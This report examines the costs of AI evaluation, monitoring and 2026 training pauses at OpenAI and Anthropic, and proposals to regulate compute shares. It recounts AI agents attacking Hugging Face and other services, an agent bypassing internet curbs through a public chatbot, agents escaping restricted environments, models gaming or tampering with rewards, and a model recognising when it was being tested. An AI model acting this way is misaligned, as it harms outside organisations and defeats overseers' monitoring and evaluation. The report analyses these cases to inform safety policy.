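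METR's best-known tests, which measure the length of tasks that AI models can complete, illustrate why evaluation gets more expensive as models improve. A task's length is the time it takes a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 12 hours, but the range was 5 to 66 hours.

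To narrow such a range, an evaluator needs longer tasks and measurements of how long people take to do them. Paying three people $150 an hour to attempt each of 50 tasks would cost $270,000 if the tasks averaged 12 hours, and almost $1.5 million if they averaged 66 hours. If each attempt by the model cost $100, ten attempts at every task would cost only $50,000.

The evaluator can reuse the human results for later models, but only until the tasks become too easy for them. A $270,000 set of tasks costs $30,000 per model if it is used for nine models and $90,000 if it is used for three. Rapid progress therefore makes each evaluation more expensive even if the price of compute stays the same. Lee also points out that these tasks are well defined and easy to verify, unlike much real work. Testing models on messier work would take more human judgment, since people may disagree about whether a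 job was done well.

Some evaluations now need monitoring too. Models have gained access to real computer systems during security tests, so Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out extra precautions for outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic asks them to verify the environment's configuration before every evaluation, confirm that each task can be solved, and have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision. It also asks them to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout. The environment checks add mostly staff time, while the monitoring adds compute to every run, and testers may run an evaluation thousands of times.

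Anthropic had previously reduced the compute it used for monitoring by watching only some high-risk evaluations in real time and reviewing samples of other transcripts afterwards. Reviewing a random tenth of the transcripts takes a tenth of the compute, but if only one run goes wrong, the sample has a 90 percent chance of missing it.

### Searching old records

A developer that doesn't monitor something as it happens may have to search for problems later. In August 2026, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first review of security incidents had missed, and one of them contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. At a hypothetical 5 cents per review, having Claude review the flagged transcripts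 would cost $460,000, and having it review all of them would cost about $24 million.

OpenAI is searching its own records for unauthorized activity by its agents, reportedly at a cost of more than $500,000 a day (The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*). In 2024, OpenAI spent an average of about $19 million a day on compute, and its fleet has grown enormously since then. The search is expensive for a safety project but would be a very small part of the company's total budget.

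Such searches are possible only if the developer kept records. A misapplied setting at Anthropic stopped its bioweapon filters from blocking or logging anything in 133 million conversations with contractors. Anthropic then had to have Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had written in the raw transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Claude flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams.

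Keeping complete records is expensive too. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractical, and that the data are held by several companies that don't share them. AI developers have an advantage because much of their agents' work runs on their own systems.

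### Why people become the bottleneck

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes offline monitoring, in which AI monitors flag transcripts from a company's internal agents and people judge whether the activity is concerning and what to do about it. As with the output of research agents, the number of flags can grow much faster than the number of people able to judge them.

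Anthropic ran into this problem with its training environments, the simulated tasks it uses for RL. Automated tools looked for environments that let a model cheat, and a person had to judge each flag. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training too long. When Anthropic stopped to check them all, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its main training mix.

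Counting review hours as if they were all equally good can be misleading. A reviewer who expects most alerts to be false may dismiss a real one, especially when hurried. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71 percent of staff in corporate security centers, who face thousands of alerts a day, experience burnout. Similarly, Anthropic has seen some customers who approve an agent's actions one at a time stop paying attention to the requests. It introduced a mode in which Claude presents its whole plan for approval before it starts. This requires less attention, but people have to judge the plan before they see how it turns out.

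Developers can replace some human review with AI labor, as Anthropic does when automated review narrows 100,000 transcripts to about 50. They also need people to build and repair the monitors. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, though only part of that work concerned monitoring. Some of the people best able to judge a strange transcript are alignment researchers, and the time they spend on false alarms takes them away from their research. Figures for monitoring compute don't include this lost time.

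Clearer rules could save some of that time. Chetan Arora, a software expert at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against. If nobody has written down what an agent may do, reviewers have to settle that question for every alert.

### How much monitoring slows the work

An agent that has to wait for approval loses time even if the monitor approves everything. Anthropic's agents each made roughly 45 decisions an hour in August. If every check took 2 seconds, each agent would wait 90 seconds an hour, or 2.5 percent of its time. At 20 seconds per check, it would wait a quarter of the time. The chips can serve other agents while it waits, so the developer loses speed more than compute. The developer can recover some of that speed by running more agents, unless the work must be done in sequence.

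Offline monitoring doesn't slow agents down, but it can't stop an action that has already happened. In March 2026, an agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it (Srikumar and Nguyen). OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something concerning. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, so an agent could continue for up to an hour after detection.

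The rule gives researchers a strong reason to want accurate monitors. If a false alarm stopped a training run on 10,000 chips for three hours, the developer would lose up to 30,000 chip-hours. That is nearly 40 times the maximum Chen and colleagues could have used to train models with all 1,601 of their alignment methods. A pause of the same length after a real alarm would lose just as many chip-hours, but it might prevent another break-in.

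### Keeping models easy to monitor

Monitoring may not keep working as well as it does now. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended (*Technical primer*, 2026). AISI has tracked the properties that monitorability depends on in tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A developer may then have to spend more on each check to catch as much as before.

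A developer could instead spend compute on making the model easier to monitor. An OpenAI study found that monitors work much better when they can read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and that models that think for longer are generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that thinks for longer can perform as well as a larger one that thinks briefly and be easier to monitor, but it uses more inference compute.

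Suppose the smaller model needs 30 percent more compute for the same work but is easier to monitor, which cuts the monitoring overhead from 20 percent to 10 percent. For work that takes the larger model 100 units of compute plus 20 for monitoring, the smaller model needs 130 plus 13. The developer uses 23 more units in total, so switching makes sense only if the additional problems the monitors catch matter more than anything else the developer could do with those units.

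## What developers gave up when they paused training in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training and testing, mostly after their AI models had broken into other organizations' computer systems. These were cases of capability restraint, and both companies gave something up. They have described fairly well what they stopped but have said very little about what they did with the chips in the meantime, so outsiders can't calculate how much they gave up in total.

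| What stopped | For how long | What the company did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, from late July | Hardened its research systems and extended monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | Trained and tested at smaller scale |
| All training, evaluation and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | At most 11 days, until October 1 | Had agents attack its defenses |
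| Anthropic's cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Briefly for internal tests; outside tests resumed by August 31 | Built a monitor to block escape attempts |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Built a similar monitor for training |

### OpenAI's summer pauses

On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had also hacked four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, safer way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could resume (OpenAI).

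The two-week pause in RL, which OpenAI announced on August 18, was narrower. OpenAI held back its largest run for longer, until smaller runs had given it more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the large run had restarted on August 28 but that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. If the hold on the large run began on July 20, it lasted 39 days. But OpenAI hasn't said when the hold began or when the run would otherwise have finished, so the delay is unknown.

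OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, a model not involved in the Hugging Face attack. On August 7 it concluded that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. It stopped much of the work until it could move that work to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may be the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. It is also the closest of these cases to what Carlsmith recommends, because OpenAI acted on an evaluation rather than waiting for Astra to do damage.

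Astra was on sale by early September. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the slowdown, so outsiders can't tell how late the release was. The company wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures.

### How the September pause began and ended

On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the agent's training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI may learn something from the abandoned model, but it can't release the product it was using the compute to build.

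OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but didn't announce this until October 23 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days for the pause, counted from the day of the incident. OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after stopping the first run, and disclosed it on September 25, so some of the work may have stopped for as little as six days.

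OpenAI had decided not to resume until it had tested its defenses further and confirmed that it had closed the gap. During those tests, teams of agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported finding no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met its conditions. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times).

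OpenAI lost AI labor as well as training time during this pause. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had measured 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If all those agents had relied on the paused models, OpenAI would have lost about 25 agent-workdays per person over the eight weekdays before October 1. The true loss was probably smaller, since less capable models could do some of the work and OpenAI used some agents to test its defenses.

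Alignment researchers may have lost the use of AI agents too. In the worked example earlier in this report, these researchers keep making progress for as long as a developer holds back. A pause that stops nearly all work with the strongest models yields much less alignment progress per day than in that example.

### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations, and briefly stopped its own, after discovering that Claude had gained access to real computer systems during three tests. Anthropic had removed the model's cyber safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in an outside tester's setup had given Claude internet access.

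Halting these evaluations made sense because they had become dangerous, but it also removed a tool for restraint. While outside testers waited, Anthropic received less evidence about how well its unreleased models could hack, so it had less information for deciding whether to slow down.

Anthropic also paused the training environments it considered riskier. It told Axios that it wanted time to add real-time monitoring and better isolate its test systems (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By August 31, most RL was running again, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor (Anthropic).

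Earlier in the year, Anthropic had held back in ways that attracted less attention. In February it threw away three days of RL on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month so that the teams responsible could test and repair them.

Anthropic later ran an experiment that suggests these repairs were worthwhile. It trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its restricted environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own rewards. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of the April freeze, since only some of the environments in the company's normal training mix were flawed.

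### The 150 engineers

Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in early April, well before the July disclosures, so the summer pauses didn't free these people for safety work. Some researchers also left pretraining and RL temporarily to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

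Two months of work by 150 engineers would cost $7.2 million, assuming $150 an hour and 160 hours a month. That is less than 0.1 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The features those engineers would otherwise have built were probably worth more than their wages, but Anthropic hasn't estimated how much revenue it gave up.

This was mostly a transfer to security, not to alignment research. Better security can keep a misbehaving model from doing harm and keep thieves from stealing it, but it does little to explain why the model misbehaves.

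### Where the freed chips went

Neither company has published how it used the compute that its pauses freed. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI "shifted resources towards safety", which may mean staff, chips or both. OpenAI also wrote that it was moving safety and alignment work to its new secure systems first. This gave that work priority, but some of it may also have had to wait until those systems were available.

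Some of the chips may have gone to other capability research, because OpenAI kept training at smaller scale. It said those runs were for testing its safeguards and the models' behavior, but researchers can also learn from small runs how to train a stronger model. Expanded monitoring would have taken some compute too.

OpenAI could also have used the chips to serve customers. By September 11, demand for Astra had strained its compute so much that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Chips that stood idle during the September pause could therefore have earned money if they were suitable for this work. OpenAI hasn't said whether it used any of them this way.

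How much a developer lost by pausing training depends on what it did with the freed chips. Suppose OpenAI had only the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2025, used half for research and paused a tenth of that half for two weeks. That would free 85,000 chips for 336 hours, or about 29 million chip-hours, worth roughly $57 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI would have lost all of that value if the chips sat idle, but only the difference in value between the planned training and the replacement work if they did something else useful.

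Alignment teams would have struggled to use so much compute at short notice. The amount is more than 35,000 times the most that Chen and colleagues could have used for training in their main experiment. A developer that wants a pause to benefit alignment research would need large experiments ready to start and people to run them. OpenAI had recently lost several of its leading safety staff, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

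### Affordable restraint or overdue repairs

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. She thinks a pause shouldn't have a fixed length and that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to (Axios).

Later events give her some support. OpenAI stopped important training for two weeks and soon afterwards had more demand than it could serve. In September, Sam Altman talked with staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals (Siddiqui), and the company's chief scientist called for an industry slowdown. They would have been less likely to raise the idea if the first pause had badly damaged the company.

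Still, customers were buying a model that OpenAI had largely developed before the pause. Any loss from delayed research would appear later, when OpenAI's next models arrived late or turned out weaker than they might have been.

Critics see the pauses as a response to poor preparation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes from the September escape that OpenAI's August improvements weren't enough. The run didn't stop automatically as expected, and people stopped it only about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes Anthropic's RL pause as a reaction to the alarming things its models were learning from their training data.

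The critics have the better explanation for most of these pauses. OpenAI hadn't monitored all training runs that used tools, and Anthropic had been creating environments faster than it could check them. Both could have fixed more of these problems earlier without stopping so much work at once, so part of what they lost resulted from earlier neglect. The slowdown of Astra is the main exception, though OpenAI still had to catch up on security before it could proceed.

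A company that considers only its own compute may have little reason to prepare better. Over a year, OpenAI's 20 percent monitoring overhead equals 73 days of the monitored inference. OpenAI's two pauses in RL lasted at most 25 days in total. By this crude measure, a company appears to give up less compute by going without monitors and stopping after each incident than by monitoring all year.

The comparison leaves out harm to others. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, and many of them presumably had to investigate. A developer that doesn't pay for such harm will spend too little on preventing it. The cost of idle chips alone won't change that, but public anger and the threat of regulation may.

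### Why a long pause could cost much more

Researchers can often fill a short pause with other useful work, such as analyzing old results or fixing software. Suppose a team has ten days of such work that it would have to do anyway. A 14-day pause then delays its next model by only 4 days, while a 180-day pause delays it by 170. Scaling up the 4-day delay in proportion to the length of the pause would give an estimate of only 51 days.

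OpenAI also continued to plan for growth. *Pacing our model development*, the OpenAI newsletter that discussed its slowdown, announced that the company had joined a project in Ohio to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure. Investors and suppliers could reasonably expect training to resume soon. In a pause of a year or more, a developer might still have to pay for training chips it had ordered, its customers might tire of an aging model, and its researchers might look for other jobs.

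The companies also chose when to stop and what to leave running, so they presumably thought they could tolerate these pauses. A mandatory government slowdown might stop work that a company would have given up almost anything else to protect.

What a developer loses in a longer pause may depend on whether its rivals pause too. Rivals have little time to overtake a company that stops for two weeks, but they could do so if it stopped alone for a year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. A joint pause would remove the danger of being overtaken and leave customers with no newer model to switch to, but the public would wait longer for any benefits from the next models.

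## Proposed rules for compute shares and how to check them

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each decided when to pause, when to resume and what to do with the chips in between. A rule on compute shares would take some of those choices from them. The most detailed proposal is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan borrowed. It appeared a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. *Pacing* means delaying the date at which anyone builds AI above a given level of capability. The group worked out its ideas in about a week and calls them tentative.

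### Four options, from simple to difficult

The group would start with a temporary pause ordered by the government, the option that takes the least preparation. For example, the government could require companies to use all their compute for external inference and leave idle any chip that isn't serving customers. Auditors could check this fairly easily, but companies could generate training data before the pause and use it afterwards, and their staff could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

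Under the second option, a company would use at least 70 percent of its compute for external inference and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. This would be a large change. Paying customers account for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending by Gan's reading, and external inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Companies would have to find buyers for the additional inference, and some of their training chips may not suit it. The government would also measure the capabilities of unreleased models and adjust the two minimums if progress were too fast or too slow.

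Under the third option, a company could use an AI model to help with AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The group recommends choosing either this age limit or the compute minimums, though it would allow a safety minimum alongside the age limit.

The fourth option is a ceiling on risk, with outside assessors estimating the risk from each company. The group considers this the best system if a government can run it well.

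### Why publication would replace a test of what counts as safety

A minimum compute share for safety research would give companies even more reason to relabel capability research as safety. The AI Futures Project would have auditors check whether the company published the work, which is simpler than having regulators tell the two kinds of research apart. A company that used the chips reserved for safety to do capability research would pay for all the compute and share the results with all its competitors.

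This should discourage the leading companies most. A company that trails its rivals has less to lose by publishing, since they may already know what it has found.

The group would begin with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow even if companies spent all of it on capability research. The companies would publish the results of every job and all the code, apart from agreed exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more, case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any capability progress was disclosed. Once this produced safety progress without much capability progress, the minimum could rise to 25 percent.

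Anthropic's safety work probably used between 3 and 4.5 percent of all its compute in one week of July 2026, so the starting minimum would require slightly more than the company already does. The new burden would be publishing the share. A 25 percent minimum would require roughly six to eight times the share used that week, and safety teams that are already short of reviewers might not use the extra compute well. The proposal also allows companies to donate the surplus to outside safety nonprofits.

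A requirement to publish can lower the quality of the research. Safety experiments are most informative on a company's newest models and production code, which it least wants competitors to see. If it had to publish everything, it might run the experiments on older code, and the results might not carry over. One method that Anthropic's agents found using small models made no measurable difference to a production model.

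The publication rule works especially badly for restraint tools. A company can publish a study of monitoring, but if it publishes the monitor it uses, attackers can learn to evade it. Auditors could grant exceptions, but they would then have to judge each project individually, which the rule was meant to avoid.

The group thinks it would be about as good for companies to keep the research private while auditors confirm that it is safety work and estimate how much the company could gain from its capability insights. This would protect production secrets but bring back the difficult judgment about what counts as safety.

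### How much time the minimum shares would buy

The AI Futures Project modeled the 70 and 25 percent minimums as starting when AI has fully automated coding. The minimums leave 5 percent of compute for capability research, and the project assumed that the safety research would advance capability as much as another 5 percent would. In the model, the rule therefore slows progress as much as one that leaves 10 percent for capability research and has no spillover from safety research.

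In the group's model, companies spend most of the extra time at relatively low levels of capability. The group considers this a serious flaw in its proposal because it would rather have those months late in the takeoff, when moving too fast is most dangerous and AI systems can do the most for alignment research.

Gan's formula, in which the pace of research varies with the square root of research compute, gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect. The figures below come from applying it to several rules, using the fleet growth and starting shares from his main scenario.

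| Rule | Compute for capability research | Pace at the start | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 percent | 100 percent | 18 months |
| A third of research compute goes to safety | 37 percent | 86 percent | 20 months |
| Capability research gets at most 20 percent | 20 percent | 63 percent | 24 months |
| 70 and 25 percent minimums, with spillover | 10 percent, effectively | 45 percent | 28 months |
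| 70 and 25 percent minimums, without spillover | 5 percent | 32 percent | 33 months |

With spillover, the minimums add about ten months, about nine of them in the first half of the rise in capability. The second half takes just under four months, compared with about three at full speed, which is consistent with the group's criticism. The minimums slow the second half so little because 5 percent of a growing fleet soon becomes a lot of chips. If the fleet doubles every six months, capability researchers have as many chips after 20 months as they had before the rule, and much better AI labor to use them with.

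All these numbers depend on the assumption that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute. If compute matters less, with an exponent of 0.31 instead of 0.5, the starting pace under the minimums with spillover would be 61 percent of full speed instead of 45 percent.

A government could tighten the shares as models improve, or limit the number of chips instead of the percentage. felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on the compute that companies use for research and development, a progressive tax on research compute below the cap, and a separate cap on individual training runs as a backstop. The government would adjust all three as evidence came in. Companies would keep their most valuable research and drop projects that weren't worth the tax. The tax would become less effective over time, because companies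 would be willing to pay more as AI became more valuable.

This plan doesn't require anyone to spend more on safety, so it avoids having to define safety research. It would raise revenue that a government could spend on safety, but a company could respond by using every freed chip to serve customers.

felipecalerof also explains why a short pause may buy no useful time at all. Hardware and algorithms keep improving while developers wait, so progress afterwards is faster than it would have been. If the pause ends before the stage at which preparation is most useful, developers could pass through that stage a little faster than if they had never paused. Lifland has the same worry about rules that only delay training runs. Researchers would accumulate better software that they weren't yet using, which could cause a sudden jump later or fall into the hands of thieves.

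### Limits on the age of models and on risk

The age limit slows development most when progress is fastest. Suppose new models double the speed of AI research every three months. A nine-month-old model would then give researchers an eighth of the newest one's speed. If doubling took 18 months, the older model would give them 71 percent. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly would therefore expect to lose little by accepting the rule, as the AI Futures Project points out. The group modeled the rule and found that, compared with the compute minimums, it allows faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels, as the group wanted.

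A company could sell a new model to the public before using it for its own research, which would give outsiders time to find the model's flaws. This would also delay when a model first has both the ability and the opportunity to sabotage AI research.

Alignment researchers would also lose their best AI labor unless the rule exempted them. With an exemption, they would have better agents than capability researchers for nine months at a time, much longer than the one-month head start suggested by the forecaster discussed earlier. But the exemption would bring back the incentive to label capability work as safety work. One solution is to allow newer models only within the published safety share.

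Under the risk ceiling, several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk from each company's operations over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and require each company to stay below a limit. Unlike minimum shares, the ceiling would let a company move faster in return for using a less efficient but safer design, paying for better monitors or giving someone the authority to withdraw a misbehaving model.

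The group illustrates the ceiling with the scenario Gan used, in which a strict safety regime lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to 40 percent. It calculates that each of three leading companies could run a takeover risk of about 1 percent a month. At that limit, their combined risk would reach 40 percent in about 17 months. But the regime is supposed to lengthen the takeoff, and over 30 months the combined risk would be almost 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent over that period, the ceiling for each company would have to be closer to 0.6 percent a month. For comparison, the group notes that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

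Assessors would find it very hard to distinguish 0.6 percent from 1 percent. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says that evaluators struggle to learn anything from a test beyond the setting in which they ran it. Outside evaluators also depend on the companies for access and face possible conflicts of interest. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra after safety testers told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe, partly because the model recognized about half the time that they were testing it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

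### What developers would log and publish

Counting chips is easier than measuring risk. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. Dean and Larsen's November 2026 scheme would turn this verification into a four-step routine.

First, a company logs the chip-hours of every job and enough detail to reconstruct its purpose. For research, the company records the person responsible, the code and data, and any other jobs or agents the job started. For customers' use, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether it uses the results for training. For monitoring, it must record which work the job monitors.

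The company then converts different kinds of chip into a common unit and uses both AI systems and people to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. It also estimates how many chips were idle.

In the third step, the developer publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its conversion rates and an estimate of its error. It also describes about 30 projects that it did not count as capability work, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

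In Dean and Larsen's made-up example of a disclosure, 7 percent of the company's compute is idle, almost twice the share used for safety research. The company could therefore hide more work by reporting busy chips as idle than by relabeling its whole safety budget.

Dean and Larsen propose that companies first include these reports in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, and later in financial disclosures, where a false statement could make the companies liable. They expect this to lead companies to check their own reports, since chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't lying.

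### What an error of 6 percent could hide

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even under such a limit. In their summary of the claim, they don't specify whether this means 6 percent of a company's total compute or 6 percent of each reported share.

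If the 6 percent error is relative to each share, it hardly matters. A company that reported using 25 percent of its compute for safety might have used 23.5 percent, and one that reported 5 percent for capability research might have used 5.3 percent.

If it means 6 percent of all compute, the error is larger than the 5 percent starting minimum for safety, and larger than the share that Anthropic's safety work probably has now. A company could do no safety research and still report 5 percent. Capability research could get 11 percent of the compute under a rule that allows 5. Gan's formula, with the same spillover as before, would then give a takeoff of 25 months instead of 28, losing about three of the ten months that the rule was supposed to add.

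The same error matters less under a looser limit. If capability research used 26 percent of compute under a 20 percent limit, it would be only about 14 percent faster than it would be at the limit. A government with imperfect auditors therefore has some reason to prefer a limit like 20 percent to a limit like 5 percent, even though the stricter limit would slow research more if companies obeyed it.

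An auditor who accounts for 94 percent of the chips in a large fleet can't rule out a hidden training run, because the other six percent can still do a great deal of computing. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that most of its recent frontier models each used at most 10²⁶ computing operations, including the later stages of training. If an H100 chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. Six percent of a year's work by the fleet that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025 would be enough to train about 13 models of that size. A commenter replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so its largest may have used more. A company would also need many experiments before it knew how to train such a model.

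### Mislabeled work and outside chips

According to Lifland, auditors have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company has no others. An age limit needs both checks as much as a compute limit does, because a company could run a forbidden model on chips the auditors don't know about.

Dean and Larsen's random sample helps with the first job. If a tenth of the compute a company labels as non-capability work is really capability work, 30 random projects have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If only a fiftieth is mislabeled, the chance falls to 45 percent. These figures assume that a reader can recognize capability research from the company's own description, so auditors should also inspect the code behind some of the sampled projects.

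Counting everything a company does as capability work would avoid the problem, but Westover and Sheffield reject this definition. They think companies should be able to use their remaining compute for safety, and that serving outside users spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. If auditors found the boundaries too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would give up the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both. Without the safety exemption, a company would have to fit its safety research under the limit on capability research.

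How auditors count monitoring also matters. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) looks for rules that are hard to game and don't discourage companies from managing risks. If monitoring counted towards a limit on capability research, a company could do more of that research by monitoring less. OpenAI's monitors add about 20 percent to the compute used by the work they cover, so the incentive to cut monitoring could be considerable. Dean and Larsen put monitoring in its own category, which removes that incentive, but companies could then mislabel other work as monitoring.

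The second job is harder because a company could rent chips through another firm, and 100,000 H100s could train a model of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. The company could also ask a customer to generate training data with its models and send the data back. This would be recorded as external inference, so capability research would count toward the company's 70 percent minimum. The AI Futures Project proposes forbidding companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

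Mislabeling capability work and using outside compute are among the attacks that most worry Dean and Larsen, partly because both can happen without deliberate deception. A manager with a limited research budget might get data from a supplier without asking how it was produced. Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly in their reports that they are doing neither.

Customers' privacy also limits what auditors can check. Some customers have agreements that stop the developer from keeping records of their conversations, so auditors can see from the log how much compute those customers used but not what they used it for. The AI Futures Project suggests interviews with whistleblowers, auditors who work inside the company, and cryptographic proofs of what software a chip ran. It thinks auditors inside the companies should be enough for domestic rules. If a government made an agreement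 with another country that might tamper with its own chips, it would need better hardware checks, such as devices that monitor the network in data centers.

### Thresholds, principles and the one-third target

Some people who want to prepare for a slowdown do not want to set compute shares now. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets out a plan from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in which the government would first define when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed that threshold, and only then, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

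Fist and colleagues aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm. They want measures that would be worth having even if dangerous automation never arrives, that target only the most harmful activities, and that don't disadvantage more cautious companies. They recommend that companies publish how far they have automated their research, but would have the law require public disclosure only about risk management. Their proposal is a much smaller intervention than the AI Futures Project's, which could take effect with little preparation.

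The threshold plan avoids giving up years of research for a danger that may not come, but it depends on someone noticing in time that the threshold has been reached. The AI Futures Project also wants aggressive pacing from about the point where AI fully automates coding, though its members are divided on whether to begin earlier. It warns that companies may already have passed more dangerous points by the time everyone agrees they have reached that one. It therefore recommends trying a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent now, so that auditors and companies can work out the details before much depends on them. Fist and colleagues' preparations would provide some of the same information, but no practice in moving compute.

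Dario Amodei's case for pacing is less specific about resources. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he argued in September 2026 that AI was speeding up its own development faster than safety research could follow, and that the attack on Hugging Face had exposed the industry's weak safeguards. He wanted companies to give their strongest models enough time and resources for alignment and testing before releasing them or using them to train successors. As a first step, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies. An auditor can't check whether resources are "enough" without a number, but these evaluators would have the kind of access that an auditor of compute shares needs.

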